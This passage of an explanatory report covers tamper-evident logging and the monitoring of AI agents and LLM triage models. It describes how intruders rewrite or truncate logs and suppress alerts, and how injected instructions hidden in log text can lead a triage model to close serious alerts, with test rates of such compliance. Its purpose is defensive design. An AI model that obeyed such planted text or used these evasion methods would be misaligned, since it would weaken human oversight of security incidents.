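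But the intruder could replace the old hashes with the recalculated ones. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, acknowledges this limit in its own log. If the same administrator controls the log and the software that checks it, the chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. To detect that, the company has to keep a recent hash where the intruder can't change it. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a scheme for smart devices that sends the current hash to a separate party with each batch of entries. If another machine holds the hash 480 but the log ends in 925, the log has been altered.

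### Keys that change after every entry

Log entries that have not yet left the computer need a different kind of protection. An intruder who steals the computer's current key should still be unable to alter earlier entries without detection. According to Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Bellare and Yee were the first to define this goal. They proposed keys that change over time. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) proposed a similar system that combines such keys with a hash chain.

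The computer shares its first key, A_1, with a trusted machine. For each entry, it calculates a tag and then a new key:

tag_i = MAC(A_i, h_i)

A_{i+1} = H(A_i)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a value that only someone with the key can calculate. The computer erases each key as soon as it has the next one. If an intruder takes over after the third entry, the only key left is A_4. Nobody can run H backwards to get A_2 or A_3, so the intruder can change the second entry and recalculate the hashes, but can't produce matching MACs. The trusted machine can derive every key from A_1 and find the mismatch.

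If the intruder arrives before the computer has replaced the latest key, the latest entry is unprotected. The trusted machine must check every tag. Ma and Tsudik point out that an intruder who has the current key can add a new entry with a valid tag, so someone who checks only the last tag could accept a log with altered earlier entries.

### Missing ends and false entries

An intruder can also delete the end of a log. If the last of three entries is deleted, the first two still form a valid chain with valid tags, so the log seems to end there. To detect the deletion, a reviewer must know from another source how many entries there should be.

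The computer could send a signed entry count to another machine every minute, and that machine could raise an alarm if entries were missing or the signal stopped. The only entries an intruder could then delete without being noticed would be those written since the last signal. Some alarms would be false, because network faults also interrupt signals. Writing log entries at a fixed rate would serve the same purpose, but Ma and Tsudik object that it wastes capacity because real events are unevenly spaced.

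One proposed defense combines the tags for all log entries into a single tag and erases the individual ones. An intruder who deletes the last entries then cannot calculate the combined tag for the rest. An old tag left on the disk can defeat this protection. Zhao and colleagues point out that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, stores its tags unencrypted, so an intruder can delete recent entries and restore an older tag. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores.

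Schneier and Kelsey note that once an attacker controls a computer, it will write whatever the attacker wants. No cryptographic method can ensure that entries logged after that point are true. A hash chain would preserve a faked transcript like those in the July incident just as it would a real one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) applies these methods to AI agents. For each action, the system records what the agent proposed, which safety checks ran, whether a person approved it, what happened and who delegated the task. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering without false alarms. This is expected, because the hashes guarantee detection if the software works correctly. The overhead was low, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At a million events a day, that is about 48 seconds of processing and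 half a gigabyte of storage.

Bindschaedler and colleagues do not promise that every event reaches the recorder, so the system can miss events, as ordinary logging can. It can also publish a hash on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this useful when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed on a third party to trust. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain and write-once storage are enough.

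### Separating the monitor from what it monitors

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that a computer with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, because it can send each log entry there immediately. Many company systems now have such a connection. The monitored account should be able to add entries to the remote storage but not change or delete them. If the connection fails, entries wait on the computer, where an intruder can alter them. The storage also needs its own administrators, since anyone who runs both systems could tamper with both. Write-once storage costs money, and it keeps mistakes and personal data until the retention period ends, which can conflict with privacy law.

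Triage models need limits too. A company could let its model raise the priority of any alert but close only those that a fixed rule, not the model, has classified as minor. An injected instruction then couldn't make the model close a serious alert. Shah recommends giving agents as few tools as possible, requiring human approval for changes and checking each proposed command automatically. A model that can only read logs cannot run a planted command.

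The main drawback is that people must review every serious alert, including the false ones, which could be a lot of work if severity ratings are as unreliable as they were in Intezer's data. This review would not cover attacks that raise only minor alerts, and an analyst could still close a serious case because of a misleading summary. Pandey and Bhujang therefore suggest that a model cite the log fields behind any benign verdict.

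Passing log text to the model as data, clearly separated from its instructions, reduces the risk but does not remove it. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, 75 percent of summaries were still vulnerable to imitated formatting when the fields were marked as untrusted. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) attributes prompt injection to a basic limitation of current language models, so better marking may not be enough.

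A stricter design withholds free text and gives the model only the counts, times and types of events. This gives attackers few ways to insert instructions, but the model can't check a web request for an attack without reading it. Filtering out suspicious words causes a milder version of the same problem because those words may be evidence, so the company should keep the original text for its analysts.

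The company can test whether the monitoring still works by planting harmless events that should raise an alert. For example, a test account could open a fictional customer's file every hour. If no alert arrives within ten minutes, someone may have deleted the log or disabled the rule, or the triage model may have wrongly closed the case. With this hourly test, a complete failure would go unnoticed for at most about 70 minutes.

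A weakness that appears only some of the time takes more tests to find. Suppose the company plants harmless instructions in test entries, and the triage model follows them 68 percent of the time. One test would miss the weakness 32 percent of the time, but three independent tests would all miss it about 3 percent of the time.

Planted events take staff time, because somebody has to keep them from triggering a real response. Each test covers only one route through the system, so a test on the customer database does not show whether email monitoring works. An intruder who recognises the test account can let its alerts through and suppress the others. Varying the test accounts and times makes this harder, but the company then needs a list of tests so analysts can tell them from real attacks. It has to keep that list where an intruder can't read it.
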